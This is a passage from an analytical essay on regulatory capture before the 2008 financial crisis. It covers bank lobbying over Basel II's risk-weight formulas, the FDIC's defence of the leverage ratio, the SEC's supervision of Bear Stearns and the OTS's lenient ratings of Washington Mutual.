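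### Who supplied the ideas

The theory came mostly from academic finance. In 1974 the economist Robert Merton, later a partner in LTCM, described a borrower as defaulting when the value of its assets fell below its debts. Oldrich Vasicek extended the idea to whole portfolios of loans, and Michael Gordy, an economist at the Federal Reserve, worked out the conditions under which such a model gives a loan the same capital requirement whichever bank holds it. The Committee wanted this property because it kept the rules simple enough to use across many banks and countries. The drawback was that the formula ignored whether a bank had made all its loans in one region or to one kind of borrower.

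The banks' risk managers contributed some of the numbers used in the Basel II formula. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes how it "reverse engineered" the correlations for household loans. The Committee collected large international banks' figures for economic capital, the amount a bank itself calculates it needs, and looked for the correlations that would make its own formula produce those figures. It did a similar exercise with supervisors' records of past losses.

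So even R, which the Committee chose, came partly from the banks. A higher correlation means more capital, and mortgages were assigned 0.15, well above the 0.04 for credit cards, so the formula was not especially lenient to them. But a supervisor who sets a formula to match the capital banks think they need is unlikely to discover that they all need more.

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for large American and European banks, started the campaign to use banks' own risk estimates. Lall traces it from November 1997, when the IIF began arguing that banks' measurements tracked risk better than Basel I's arbitrary weights. Regulators were sceptical at first. Economists at the Bank of England saw "significant hurdles", and two Fed economists found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first draft, in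 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs.

The IIF lobbied the Committee in private and published a report in February 2000 on the soundness of banks' models. By the middle of that year, every member of the Committee had come to accept the IIF's position, and its working group on credit risk had begun informal work with the IIF. The second draft, in 2001, set out the new approach in detail.

The IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, was a close friend of William McDonough, the New York Fed president who had told the FOMC about LTCM's debts. McDonough chaired the Basel Committee from 1998 to 2003, during most of its work on Basel II. Small American banks joined the debate only after the second draft. By then, according to an officer of one of their associations, the modelling approach was "already set in stone".

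### Evidence for and against industry influence

Lall calls the result regulatory capture, and his case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard than the earlier Federal Reserve cases do. The Committee had itself stated the public interest by promising to maintain the level of capital, and the American trial suggested that the new rules would lower it. The industry had also plainly lobbied for the change. Lall does not fully show, however, that this lobbying changed the members' minds. He relies mainly on the order of events and on personal ties, and the Committee had good reasons of its own to replace Basel I.

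Lall's evidence is stronger on some details. In the 1999 draft, the safest-rated slices of a securitisation had a risk weight of 20 percent. After banks and their lobbies called the weights excessive, the Committee cut this to 7 percent for banks using internal ratings but left it at 20 percent for others. A large bank using internal ratings then needed 56 cents of capital for every $100 of these securities, instead of $1.60. The Committee also dropped a planned charge for the risks of credit derivatives after the derivatives industry objected. One former Committee member told Lall that the industry had convinced them these products needed less capital, and that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

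The treatment of value-at-risk is the best evidence of cognitive capture, because regulators kept the industry's method despite signs that it worked badly. In the Committee's own tests, banks' models produced widely different capital requirements for the same portfolio. Around the time of Russia's debt crisis, the American bank Bankers Trust lost more than its model's daily limit on five days in one quarter. With a sound model, the expected number of such days would have been less than one. The International Monetary Fund criticised these models in December 1998 for giving too little weight to extreme events. According to Lall, nobody on the Committee questioned their use when it drafted Basel II in 1999.

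Respect for academic finance may explain this as well as lobbying does. Pagliari (2012), in *How Can We Mitigate Capture in Financial Regulation?*, quotes Adair Turner, then chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, on "regulatory capture through the intellectual zeitgeist". Turner thought the ideas of the time had allowed banking lobbies to hold sway. On this view, theory helped the lobbying because the banks' request for lower capital requirements sounded like a request for better science.

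Kevin Young, a political scientist who studied the Committee's archives and interviewed participants, is more sceptical. In *Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012), he agreed that lobbyists had unprecedented access but found that it did not always bring influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. In his earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), he found that a campaign's success depended strongly on whether businesses disagreed with one another.

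Roman Goldbach counted which proposals made it into the final agreement. International banks won 17 and lost 26, a success rate of 40 percent. American regulators won 18 and lost 18, and the Committee itself won 28 and lost 17. These figures hardly suggest that banks dictated the text, but the count gives every proposal the same weight, and a bank would accept losing a dozen technical points to win the right to estimate its own risks. Goldbach does not reject the idea of capture. He attributes influence both to national alliances of politicians and firms and to international alliances of regulators and banks.

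In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) used leaked accounts of the Committee's negotiations to compare regulators' positions with those of banks. The study covered five large countries and the European Union, and 30 issues in Basel II and its successor, Basel III. A regulator was 30 percent more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it. The views of smaller banks made no difference, even where their combined market share was larger, so it is hard to argue that regulators were simply protecting their national economies.

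The link was strongest for regulators who had worked at large banks. Kwak would expect this if people trust their own group, but it could also reflect expertise, loyalty to former employers or the kind of person governments appoint. Haselmann and colleagues think the influence of large banks is the most likely explanation, but accept that their data cannot clearly separate it from the others.

### Why the FDIC insisted on a leverage ratio

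The FDIC took part in QIS-4 with the other agencies, and all of them found the results unacceptable. In September 2005 they announced a slower start, with limits on how far a bank's capital requirement could fall in the first three years, and agreed to keep the existing leverage ratio. Unlike the others, the FDIC thought the formula itself was at fault and said it would support Basel II only if the leverage ratio stayed.

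The leverage ratio measures capital as a share of a bank's total assets, so a higher ratio means less leverage. American regulators required at least 4 percent for a bank to count as adequately capitalised and 5 percent to count as well capitalised. Because the ratio is not adjusted for risk, a bank could not meet these minimums by making more optimistic risk estimates.

The FDIC's staff calculated that if the 26 groups' banks held only enough capital to count as well capitalised under Basel II's risk-based test, 17 of the 26 would be undercapitalised by the leverage standard. Under Basel I's risk weights, the number would be three. Three of the 17 would have capital of less than 2 percent of their assets. The staff pointed out that regulators might have to close a bank with so little capital, even though Basel II would rate it as having 25 percent more capital than it needed to survive a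 loss expected about once in a thousand years.

The FDIC's staff compared the banks' estimates with their past losses to test whether better data would solve the problem, as supporters of Basel II hoped. The banks had predicted credit losses of $43.7 billion over the next twelve months, about double the $21.5 billion they lost in 2004. Their predicted loss rate was also above the average for the previous twenty years. The staff therefore expected capital to fall even further if banks used more realistic estimates. On this evidence, the Committee's formula required too little capital, and the banks had not rigged the trial.

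The FDIC's job probably explains much of its caution. When an insured bank fails, the FDIC's fund pays the depositors, so the agency has reason to think about unlikely disasters. Powell told the Senate that banks had operated with such low capital before, "but ultimately at a great cost to that safety net". He also listed dangers that Basel II's main requirements left out, including a shortage of cash and losses on long-term loans when interest rates rise. The FDIC's staff looked at the insured banks separately from their parent companies, because the fund's losses would come from the insured banks.

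The mix of banks the FDIC supervised also mattered. The large groups that would use Basel II were mostly supervised by the Fed and the OCC, so the FDIC had less contact with their managers and risk departments. This fits Kwak's account of how relationships influence regulators. But the FDIC also supervised many small banks, which feared that lower requirements would give larger rivals an advantage, and Powell devoted part of his testimony to this concern. An agency that favoured small banks might have said much the same about Basel II. The FDIC's calculations are still evidence in their own right, and anyone could check them against past losses.

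Personality and ideology explain less. Powell was a banker himself, having run a bank in Texas before President George W. Bush appointed him. His successor, Sheila Bair, was a long-time advocate of the leverage ratio. Risk.net's *FDIC approves Basel II* reports that when the agencies approved the American version of Basel II, she said they had agreed to keep every bank under the transitional limits until a study had cleared the new rules or the agencies had fixed any defects. American Banker's *How Hoenig, Norton Wield Influence on FDIC Board* recounts that, years later, two other members of the FDIC's board resisted Basel III unless it came with a full commitment to a leverage ratio.

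The FDIC's position makes it harder to excuse the Committee by saying that everyone believed in the models. The FDIC's experts had access to the same theory and data, and they reached a different conclusion before the crisis. The disagreement between the agencies was limited, however, since the Fed and the OCC also agreed to keep the leverage ratio.

### How much Basel II contributed to the crisis

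The American version of Basel II took effect only in April 2008, after the credit markets had frozen. American banks made their mortgage loans under Basel I's weights and the leverage ratio. Basel II's formula for loans therefore cannot have had much direct effect on these banks, although Lall (2009), in an earlier working paper, called Basel II an underlying cause of the crisis. Hunt, an FDIC official, thought the United States would have been worse off if it had adopted the new approach sooner, according to Risk.net's *FDIC: crisis validates US Basel II delay and leverage ratio*.

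Basel II may have mattered in less direct ways. Goldbach argues that its ideas spread during the long negotiations, well before the final agreement. Banks already used value-at-risk models to set capital for their trading, and from 2004 the SEC let large investment banks use similar methods. European countries also adopted Basel II earlier than the United States did. Lall cites the economist Martin Hellwig's finding that, before the crisis, internal ratings let large banks report capital ratios of 10 percent when their capital was only 2 percent of total assets.

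The leverage ratio did not keep American banks safe either. It counted only assets on the balance sheet, so it missed most of what Citigroup had promised to buy back through its liquidity puts. It also required the same percentage of capital against a Treasury bond and a subprime mortgage, which gave banks a reason to hold riskier assets. A leverage ratio is useful mainly as a second test, because a bank that lowers its risk estimates still has to pass it.

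### Output floors and leverage ratios since the crisis

Senator Susan Collins's provision in the Dodd-Frank Act permanently bars large American banks from using their models to reduce capital below the level that ordinary risk weights would require, according to American Banker's *Never Mind Basel III, Regulators Still Sparring Over Basel II*. In the example, a bank would need the full $40 million however low its estimates were. John Walsh, then the acting head of the OCC, objected that banks would have less incentive to build costly models properly if a simpler rule determined their capital requirement. He also worried that foreign banks would not face the same double test, according to American Banker's *Regulators Finalize Capital Rule, But Continue to Battle Over Its Impact*. Walsh was right about the incentive, although a bank still needs good models to manage its own risks.

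Basel III, which the Committee agreed in 2010, introduced an international leverage ratio that also counted off-balance-sheet exposures. The IIF called the idea a "blunt instrument". The Committee provisionally set the minimum at 3 percent, so a bank could hold assets worth up to 33 times its capital and would need $30 million of capital for $1 billion of mortgages. It postponed making the minimum binding until at least 2018.

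In December 2017 the Committee added an output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets using its own estimates, then again using the standard risk weights, and the first total may not be less than 72.5 percent of the second. If the standard weights still required $40 million of capital for the mortgages and the bank had no other assets, it would need at least $29 million, whatever default rate it assumed.

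Some regulators fought this change. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, the head of bank supervision at Germany's central bank, called output floors "a reasonable approach" because they limited complexity. About a year later he said that avoiding a floor was one of Germany's essential aims in the negotiations. Haselmann and colleagues link his reversal to the threat a floor posed to Germany's largest bank. He may simply have learned more about what a floor would cost, though that cost would have fallen on the banks.

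Banks can still use internal models to calculate capital. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, a chapter of its current framework, bases capital for mortgages on banks' own estimates of default and loss. The European Union began to phase in the output floor in 2025. The EU's floor is 55 percent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Britain plans to start its own phase-in in January 2027.

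The United States has kept the Collins floor but loosened its leverage rules for the largest banks. In November 2025 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC lowered the enhanced leverage requirement for the main banks owned by the eight largest groups from 6 percent to no more than 4 percent, effective April 2026. They argued that the old level discouraged banks from holding and trading Treasury bonds, which is a real drawback of a rule that ignores risk. The FDIC voted for the change, although it had made the leverage ratio its condition for accepting Basel II.

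## The SEC's supervision of the five large investment banks

Basel II's credit-risk formula came too late to affect American banks' lending before the crisis, but five large investment banks were already using their own models to calculate capital. In 2004 the SEC adopted a rule that allowed this at Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. In exchange, the banks let the SEC supervise their whole groups under the Consolidated Supervised Entity (CSE) programme. By the time the programme ended in September 2008, Bear Stearns had collapsed, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to the Fed's supervision.

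### A bargain prompted by European law

The SEC had long supervised broker-dealers, the companies within these groups that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Its net capital rule is meant to ensure that a broker-dealer can repay its customers if it has to close. The Mercatus Center's *US Broker-Dealer Regulation* describes the aim as more than a dollar of highly liquid assets for each dollar of liabilities. A firm starts with its capital and deducts assets it could not sell quickly. It then deducts a fixed percentage of the value of its securities, known as a haircut, in case their prices fall. The remainder must exceed a minimum.

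This rule did not cover the broker-dealers' parent companies or most of their affiliates, and Congress had given no agency explicit power to regulate an investment bank's parent company unless the parent also owned an ordinary bank. This gap became a problem for the banks because of a 2002 European Union directive, which required foreign financial groups to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group in a way "equivalent" to European supervision. Otherwise, a group could face extra capital charges or have to set up a separate holding company in Europe.

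The banks therefore needed a group supervisor. The SEC wanted to see the risks in their unregulated affiliates but had no clear authority to compel the parent companies to cooperate, so it set up a voluntary programme. Under the SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), a broker-dealer could replace the fixed haircuts with its own models if its parent agreed to examinations, group-wide risk controls and monthly reports on the group's capital. The SEC expected the use of models to reduce the deductions substantially.

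The SEC said the new method was a response to requests from the firms, which wanted capital rules closer to their own risk management. Of the 20 comment letters it received on its proposal, 17 came from financial firms or their representatives, two from individuals and one from another regulator. Most supported the plan, but one writer questioned using models if doing so would lower capital.

The SEC then loosened the rule. It dropped a plan to phase in the models over at least 18 months. It also gave up a general ban on using them for securities with no ready market, which firms had had to deduct in full. Commenters argued that a firm should only have to show that its model captured the risks of such securities. The SEC agreed, although it acknowledged that counting hard-to-sell assets as capital would "reduce the liquidity standards" of its rule. As a safeguard, it required broker-dealers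 to notify it if their capital, before deductions for market and credit risk, fell below $5 billion.

### What value at risk measures

The main model was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of possible losses based on past price movements. The SEC required a 99 percent confidence level over ten business days, so losses should exceed the estimate in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. It then multiplied the estimate by at least three, and by more if the model had performed badly in quarterly tests against actual results.

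Suppose a portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of $10 million. Then 99 percent of daily outcomes are better than a loss of 2.326 standard deviations. If daily results are independent, gains and losses partly cancel out over time, so ten-day risk is √10 (about 3.16) times one-day risk.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of daily results | Estimated from past prices | $10 million |
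| One-day VaR at 99% | $10 million × 2.326 | $23.3 million |
| Ten-day VaR at 99% | $23.3 million × √10 | $73.6 million |
| Deduction from capital | $73.6 million × 3 | $220.7 million |

The multiplier of three offers substantial protection. If markets became three times as volatile, the standard deviation would rise to $30 million and the ten-day VaR to $220.7 million, which is the amount deducted.

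But it does not protect against a kind of loss missing from the data. Suppose the portfolio consists of $10 billion of highly rated mortgage securities whose prices have typically moved by 0.1 percent a day during a housing boom. That gives the same $10 million standard deviation and the same deduction. If house prices then fall nationwide and the securities lose 5 percent of their value, the bank loses $500 million, more than twice the deduction.

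The same problem made the concession on securities with no ready market risky. Such securities seldom trade, so their recorded prices seldom change, and a model can understate their risk. Under the old treatment, a firm holding $100 million of them had to deduct the full $100 million. If their measured daily standard deviation were 0.1 percent, the VaR deduction would be $2.2 million. The SEC could add charges for risks that a model left out. Its staff later said that they had imposed fixed haircuts several times the VaR charge and had still required full deductions for some of the riskiest mortgage assets.

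### What the SEC's staff knew about Bear Stearns

In the week of March 10, 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash. Lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. On March 14 the New York Fed provided emergency money through JPMorgan Chase, which agreed two days later to buy the firm. Bear Stearns met the SEC's capital standard throughout that week, according to its own figures.

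At Senator Charles Grassley's request, the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, audited the agency's supervision of Bear Stearns. His office published the audit as *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). It drew on work by Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, who analysed staff memos and company data. Kotz found serious deficiencies but did not claim that they had caused the bank's collapse. The public version lacks many of the underlying details. Kotz had deleted 136 references at the request of the Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the supervision programme, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Calculated Risk's *Grassley* (2008).

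Inspectors were supposed to check each bank's risk controls before the SEC let the bank use its own models, but the SEC approved four of the five banks before the inspections were complete. It approved Bear Stearns in November 2005, before the inspectors had sent the bank their formal list of deficiencies. The division said it had discussed the problems with the firms and was comfortable with their answers.

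In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved responsibility for these inspections to the division. The division assumed the previous inspectors would follow up their earlier findings, but the inspectors assumed this was no longer their job. Eighteen months later the division had not completed any inspections.

The monitoring staff noticed important risks. They knew before the approval that Bear Stearns had been building up mortgage securities for years and had sometimes exceeded its own limits, but they did not try to restrict this. They also knew that its leverage was high but did not ask the firm to reduce it. Leverage reached about 33 to 1 before the collapse. In early 2006 the staff believed Bear Stearns was still managing its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, which suggests that the firm knew its leverage worried investors.

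Kyle found that in 2006 the bank's risk managers were experts in exotic derivatives, although its main business was increasingly in mortgages. The people who checked the models sat at the same desk as the traders, which made it easier to communicate but harder to stay independent. Their team was understaffed and lost important members at critical times. A review of the mortgage models should have taken place before the subprime crisis, but it was still unfinished when the bank collapsed. The SEC's staff knew about these weaknesses and, in Kotz's view, missed opportunities to press the bank to fix them.

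The traders also used their own models instead of the ones behind the VaR figures. Kyle concluded that Bear Stearns used VaR more for reporting to regulators than for managing its risks. This undermined a central argument for the 2004 rule, that the SEC could rely on these models because the banks already ran their businesses with them.

In the spring of 2006, while following problems at a Bear Stearns subsidiary, the staff identified what Kyle considered the kinds of risk that grew into the subprime crisis, but they did not push the bank to add a collapse of the subprime market to its stress tests. Kyle found no discussion in the internal memos of the worst case, in which house prices fell, borrowers defaulted and nobody would buy mortgage securities. Bear Stearns did not develop a scenario for a housing-led recession until late 2007, when its mortgage holdings had become hard to sell.

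Two hedge funds that Bear Stearns managed had collapsed that June. The bank lent to the larger fund, taking its mortgage securities as collateral. If the securities fell further, Bear Stearns would take the loss, but if they recovered, the fund's investors might share the gain. Kyle therefore thought the loan should have reduced the bank's capital at least as much as owning the securities would have, and he found no sign that the staff had insisted on this. The division replied that its treatment went beyond what Basel II required.

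Kyle also found no evidence that the division had pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008, although the bank's borrowing costs showed that investors were losing confidence. The staff seem to have been satisfied with a risk-based capital ratio above 10 percent, the Fed's standard for a well-capitalised bank holding company.

### The run that the SEC did not plan for

The SEC added its own liquidity standard to the rules it copied from bank regulation, because investment banks had no deposits and could not routinely borrow from the Fed. Each parent company had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive for a year without unsecured borrowing. Bear Stearns needed at least $5 billion and had $21 billion in early March 2008.

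The standard assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral. Erik Sirri, who headed the division, told the Senate in March 2009 that supervisors "simply did not anticipate" a run on a well-capitalised securities firm with high-quality assets (ThinkAdvisor, 2009). The division said no other regulator's model had allowed for this either.

Bear Stearns had been more cautious than the SEC. From November 2006 it sought lenders that would commit in advance to secured loans, and it ran a 60-day test that did not assume such loans would always be available. This counts against the idea that the SEC took its most damaging assumption from the bank. The assumption more likely came from thinking the SEC shared with bank regulators, who could count on a central bank to lend against good collateral. The SEC had the same confidence in collateral but could not lend, and the Fed had no routine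 arrangement for lending to investment banks.

### The division's objections and Cox's defence

The Division of Trading and Markets rejected most of the audit's reasoning in a long written response, which Kotz published with the audit. It objected that he had not interviewed its senior managers or managers at Bear Stearns. It also said that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff before writing his part, and had relied on informal notes that did not record all their work. These are fair warnings about the evidence, because a worry in a staff memo is easier to recognise as important after a crash, and staff may have discussed problems without writing a memo.

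Kotz answered that his auditors had spoken to the division weekly, and sometimes daily, for five months. They had revised one finding and dropped another after the division commented on a draft, but the division had not answered two further sets of questions. The division agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it, including one to be more sceptical of banks' risk models. Kotz thought the factual errors it alleged were minor, even if they were real.

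The division compared its standards to a ten-foot levee, built where international rules required only eight feet, that was hit by a fifteen-foot surge. It added that Bear Stearns's stress tests matched industry practice and that almost the whole banking sector had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of negligence, but a regulator that judges a bank's tests mainly by industry practice will miss a mistake that the whole industry is making.

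The division also said that the SEC's job was to check that Bear Stearns measured and controlled the risks it chose to take, not to dictate its business strategy. This principle explains much of what Kotz criticised. The staff could know about the mortgage concentration, discuss it with the bank every month and still see no reason to limit it as long as the bank appeared to be managing the risk.

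Cox was much more welcoming. He praised the recommendations and blamed the programme's design. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He thought the banks' freedom to leave at any time weakened the SEC's mandate, and he attributed the audit's main findings to the SEC's lack of specific legal authority.

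A bank that left the programme, however, would have given up its lower capital deductions and might have lost its recognised group supervisor in Europe. The division itself contradicted Cox, saying it had always believed it could require a broker-dealer or its parent to raise capital or shrink. The staff could also have finished inspections and asked harder questions under the existing law. They could have spoken to the banks' directors about how much risk the directors wanted to take, but they never did so at any of the five firms.

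InvestmentNews' *SEC criticized for poor oversight of brokerage firms* reports a different objection from Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, who said Congress had given the SEC all the authority it needed to assess risks at broker-dealers' parent companies. That authority was mainly a power to collect information, so his objection does not fully answer Cox, who wanted to set capital and liquidity standards. But the SEC had used even this power poorly. A companion audit found that almost a third of the firms covered by its older risk assessment programme had not filed the required documents, and that staff reviewed the filings of only 6 of 146 firms in depth.

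### Did the 2004 rule remove a leverage limit?

Many accounts of the crisis wrongly claim that the 2004 rule abolished a limit of 12 to 1 on investment banks' leverage and let their leverage rise above 30 to 1. Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division, made a version of this argument in American Banker in August 2008. In this account, the regulators simply gave in to the banks.

The net capital rule offered broker-dealers two tests, which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes in a note on later amendments. The first capped a firm's debts, as the rule defined them, at 15 times its net capital. The familiar figure of 12 was the level at which a firm using this test had to warn regulators. The second required net capital of at least 2 percent of certain amounts, chiefly money that customers owed the firm. According to the division's response to Kotz, the second test had existed since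 1975, and the broker-dealers in the programme were already using it. The 2004 rule therefore did not free them from the 15-times limit.

| | Before the 2004 rule | After joining the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Broker-dealer's test | Net capital of at least 2% of customer-related amounts | The same, with a minimum of $500 million |
| Broker-dealer's deductions for market risk | Mostly fixed haircuts | Mostly the bank's own models |
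| Limit on the parent company's leverage | None | None |
| Parent company's risk-based capital ratio | Not reported to the SEC | Reported monthly, with a warning if it was likely to fall below 10% |

The comparison also mixes two measures. The old ratio compared a broker-dealer's debts with its capital after deductions, while the 33 to 1 figure for Bear Stearns compared the whole group's assets with its shareholders' equity. GAO's *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009) confirms that the SEC limited leverage mainly at broker-dealers, and that the parent companies in the programme calculated risk-based ratios much as banks did.

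Sirri rejected the claim in a speech in April 2009, saying that the SEC had not undone any leverage restriction in 2004. The historical figures support him. Three of the four parent companies for which the GAO had data had leverage of 28 to 1 or more at the end of the 1998 financial year, which was higher than at the end of 2006. The economist Andrew Lo, in *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (2012), used the episode as a warning, because the claim had spread from the press into the work of prominent scholars even though the rule and the figures contradicted it.

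Even Kotz's audit came close to the same mistake. It listed both of the old tests, noted that the new programme had no leverage limit and concluded that Bear Stearns was highly leveraged "as a result". The lack of a limit may have mattered, but there was no limit before 2004 either.

The rule could still have done harm. The SEC intended it to reduce broker-dealers' deductions, which would let a firm support more business with the same capital, and the banks' leverage did rise in the last years before the crisis. The more accurate criticism is that the SEC gained access to the parent companies but did not limit their leverage, although American bank regulators had a leverage limit and the FDIC was fighting to keep it. The division reasonably considered such a limit crude, but it would not have depended on Bear Stearns's mortgage models.

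### Shared belief, thin staffing and weak law

The SEC's weak legal powers best explain the form of the programme. It could not compel the banks to take part, so it had to offer them something, and the public did gain from the SEC being able to see each bank's whole group. The SEC may have conceded too much, since the banks already needed a group supervisor for their European business. But some of them also owned thrifts and might have turned to the OTS instead, so the SEC's bargaining position was probably weaker than it looks.

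The staff was also small. About 13 people monitored the five banks in teams of three, and another seven handled inspections in an office that had no head when Kotz reported. The OCC's resident team at Citibank alone was more than twice as large. The shortage of staff explains much of why inspections went unfinished and findings were forgotten. It explains less of the failure to act on the mortgage concentration, the leverage and the weak risk managers, because the staff had noticed all of these and would not have needed many more people to tell Bear Stearns, for example, to hold fewer mortgages.

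Shared belief is the best explanation for this reluctance. The staff accepted that a bank could choose its own risks if it measured them, and that a risk-based ratio above 10 percent meant it had enough capital. The first belief suited the banks, and the staff had reason to doubt the measurements it depended on. This makes it stronger evidence of cognitive capture than the assumption about secured lending, on which Bear Stearns was more cautious than the SEC. However, letting banks choose their own risks also fitted the SEC's traditional work, which was to protect customers and ensure honest disclosure rather than decide how much risk a firm should take. The belief may have come from the agency's own history as much as from the banks.

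There is less evidence of capture in the strict sense. The banks asked for the models and lobbied openly for looser terms, and the SEC granted some of their requests for reasons it published. Foreign competition was also an influence, as many people worried before the crisis that American rules required more capital than foreign ones and drove business overseas. Kotz found no bribes or promises of jobs, but he was auditing the programme's procedures, not looking for them.

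The voluntary arrangement that Cox had criticised ended when the Fed took over supervision of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Large broker-dealers can still use internal models with the SEC's approval, but in 2019 the SEC raised the minimum capital for those that do.

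## The Office of Thrift Supervision, Washington Mutual and IndyMac

The SEC's programme for investment banks was voluntary, but the agency lost no income if a bank left because Congress set its budget. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) lost a firm's fees if the firm left its supervision. This financial incentive makes it hard to attribute the OTS's leniency to cultural or cognitive capture.

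### Fees and the choice of charter

Congress created the OTS in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, as a Treasury bureau that chartered and supervised thrifts. Regular assessments on those thrifts provided most of its funding and totalled $267.3 million in 2008. Washington Mutual Bank (WaMu), which had more than $300 billion of assets, paid the most. According to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), WaMu supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's assessment revenue from 2003 to 2008. At the 2008 total, that is about $32 million to $40 million a year.

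A lender that disliked its supervisor could seek a different charter. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, switched from a national bank charter to a thrift charter, which replaced the OCC and the Fed with the OTS as its supervisor. Kwak calls the OTS "perhaps the worst offender" among the financial agencies, because it seemed to attract fee-paying "customers" with the promise of lax regulation. WaMu's parent company also ended up with fewer supervisors. Until 2005 it owned a second bank, which the FDIC and the state of Washington supervised. When it merged that bank into WaMu, the state's examinations ended and the FDIC no longer had a regular role in examinations.

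Fees also give a regulator a reason to be strict. A bank that fails stops paying them, so an agency that depends on one large bank has a strong reason to keep it from failing. The OTS would gain from going easy on WaMu only if WaMu survived, and its officials therefore needed some reason to think it would.

### How WaMu's loans hid their risk

In 2005 WaMu's managers decided to move from traditional fixed-rate mortgages to riskier loans, partly to compete with Countrywide. They estimated in 2006 that selling a subprime loan would earn the bank 1.5 percent of the loan's value, compared with 0.19 percent for a fixed-rate loan.

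WaMu's main product was the option adjustable-rate mortgage, which made up as much as half of its new loans from 2003 to 2007. Each month the borrower could make a full payment, pay only the interest or pay a smaller minimum. On a $400,000 loan at 7 percent, a month's interest is $2,333, but the minimum payment might be $1,300. WaMu would add the unpaid $1,033 to the debt and count it as income, which accounting rules allowed if the bank could reasonably expect to collect it. After five years, or sooner if the debt had grown too much, the bank recalculated the minimum payment, which it expected to rise by an average of 60 percent.

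By the end of 2007, unpaid interest was increasing the debt on 84 percent of these loans by value, and it had added $1.42 billion to that year's income. On 73 percent of the loans, borrowers had stated their incomes without having to prove them.

### Hundreds of findings and a satisfactory rating

OTS examiners found many of the problems. From 2003 to 2008 they sent WaMu 193 memos containing 545 findings. The OTS rated the bank on the same five-point scale that the New York Fed used for Citigroup. A 2 meant that a bank was fundamentally sound and its managers were able and willing to correct its weaknesses. The FDIC, which insured WaMu's deposits, separately graded the risk to its insurance fund.

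| Examination year | OTS findings | Criticisms (the most serious findings) | OTS rating (1 is best, 5 worst) | FDIC risk grade (A is lowest risk, E highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 148 | 25 | 2 | B |
| 2004 | 116 | 11 | 2 | B, then B/C |
| 2005 | 64 | 11 | 2 | B/C |
| 2006 | 45 | 3 | 2 | B/C |
| 2007 | 68 | 1 | 2 | B/C, then C |
| 2008 | 104 | 16 | 3, then 4 | D, then E |

Understaffing explains little of this. The OTS spent about 17,800 hours on its 2003 examination of WaMu and more than 31,000 on each of the last two. In 2005 its examiners reported that the bank's checks on home loans were still less than satisfactory. They also worried that the market was "masking potentially higher credit risk", but they rated the quality of the bank's assets satisfactory.

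When the inspectors general asked why, examiners replied that a lower rating would have been hard to justify because WaMu was making money and its borrowers were paying. Under the agency's own guidance, profits and low recent losses were not enough if a thrift was taking large credit risks. They were especially poor evidence of WaMu's soundness, because the borrower in the example would be up to date after paying $1,300, and the bank would report a profit on money it had not received.

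The FDIC's examiners gave much the same reason for accepting the OTS's overall rating of 2, which the FDIC did not challenge until 2008. Yet the FDIC collected no insurance premiums from WaMu between 2003 and 2006. This is the best evidence that fees alone do not explain the ratings, but it isn't conclusive, because the FDIC relied heavily on the OTS's work and could not freely examine the bank.

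### WaMu's limits and WaMu's promises

The examiners often measured WaMu against limits the bank had set. In 2003 they noted that WaMu's own reviewers had found unacceptable errors in 29 percent of the mortgages that came through outside brokers and lenders, when the bank's limit was 8 percent. In its 2007 report, the OTS told the board to bring errors in subprime lending down to agreed tolerance levels.

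At least one examiner doubted such limits were safe. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) quotes the examiner's email about WaMu's policy of tolerating "medium" errors in 20 percent of loans. The examiner calculated that WaMu could make $4.8 billion of loans with such errors before anyone criticised it, including some loans the OTS thought nobody should make. The examiner in charge complained in reply that the OTS's own standards for subprime loans were outdated and unclear. Examiners could therefore adopt WaMu's limits without admiring the bank, because their agency had given them little else to use.

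OTS examiners also relied on WaMu to follow up on their findings. WaMu recorded its progress in its own database, and in 2006 it stopped marking which findings were repeats. The examiners said they checked the entries themselves, but the inspectors general reviewed eight reports and found examiners' signatures on only three. From late 2007 the OTS had its own tracking system, which it used for other thrifts but not for WaMu. When examiners found serious weaknesses in a department, WaMu would often replace the manager and ask for time for the new manager to fix them.

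Some examiners seem to have worried about how the bank saw them. In June 2006 the examiner in charge emailed his regional director that pressing too hard on some points might damage the OTS's credibility, because it would seem not to understand a business of WaMu's size and complexity. Kwak would call this deference to status. But in the same email the examiner argued that WaMu was making steady progress, and OTS examiners did find better checks on the bank's ordinary mortgages that year. Lawrence Carter, who led the WaMu examinations from 2004 to 2006, later told senators that the bank had made some progress, so he could not have called its progress inadequate.

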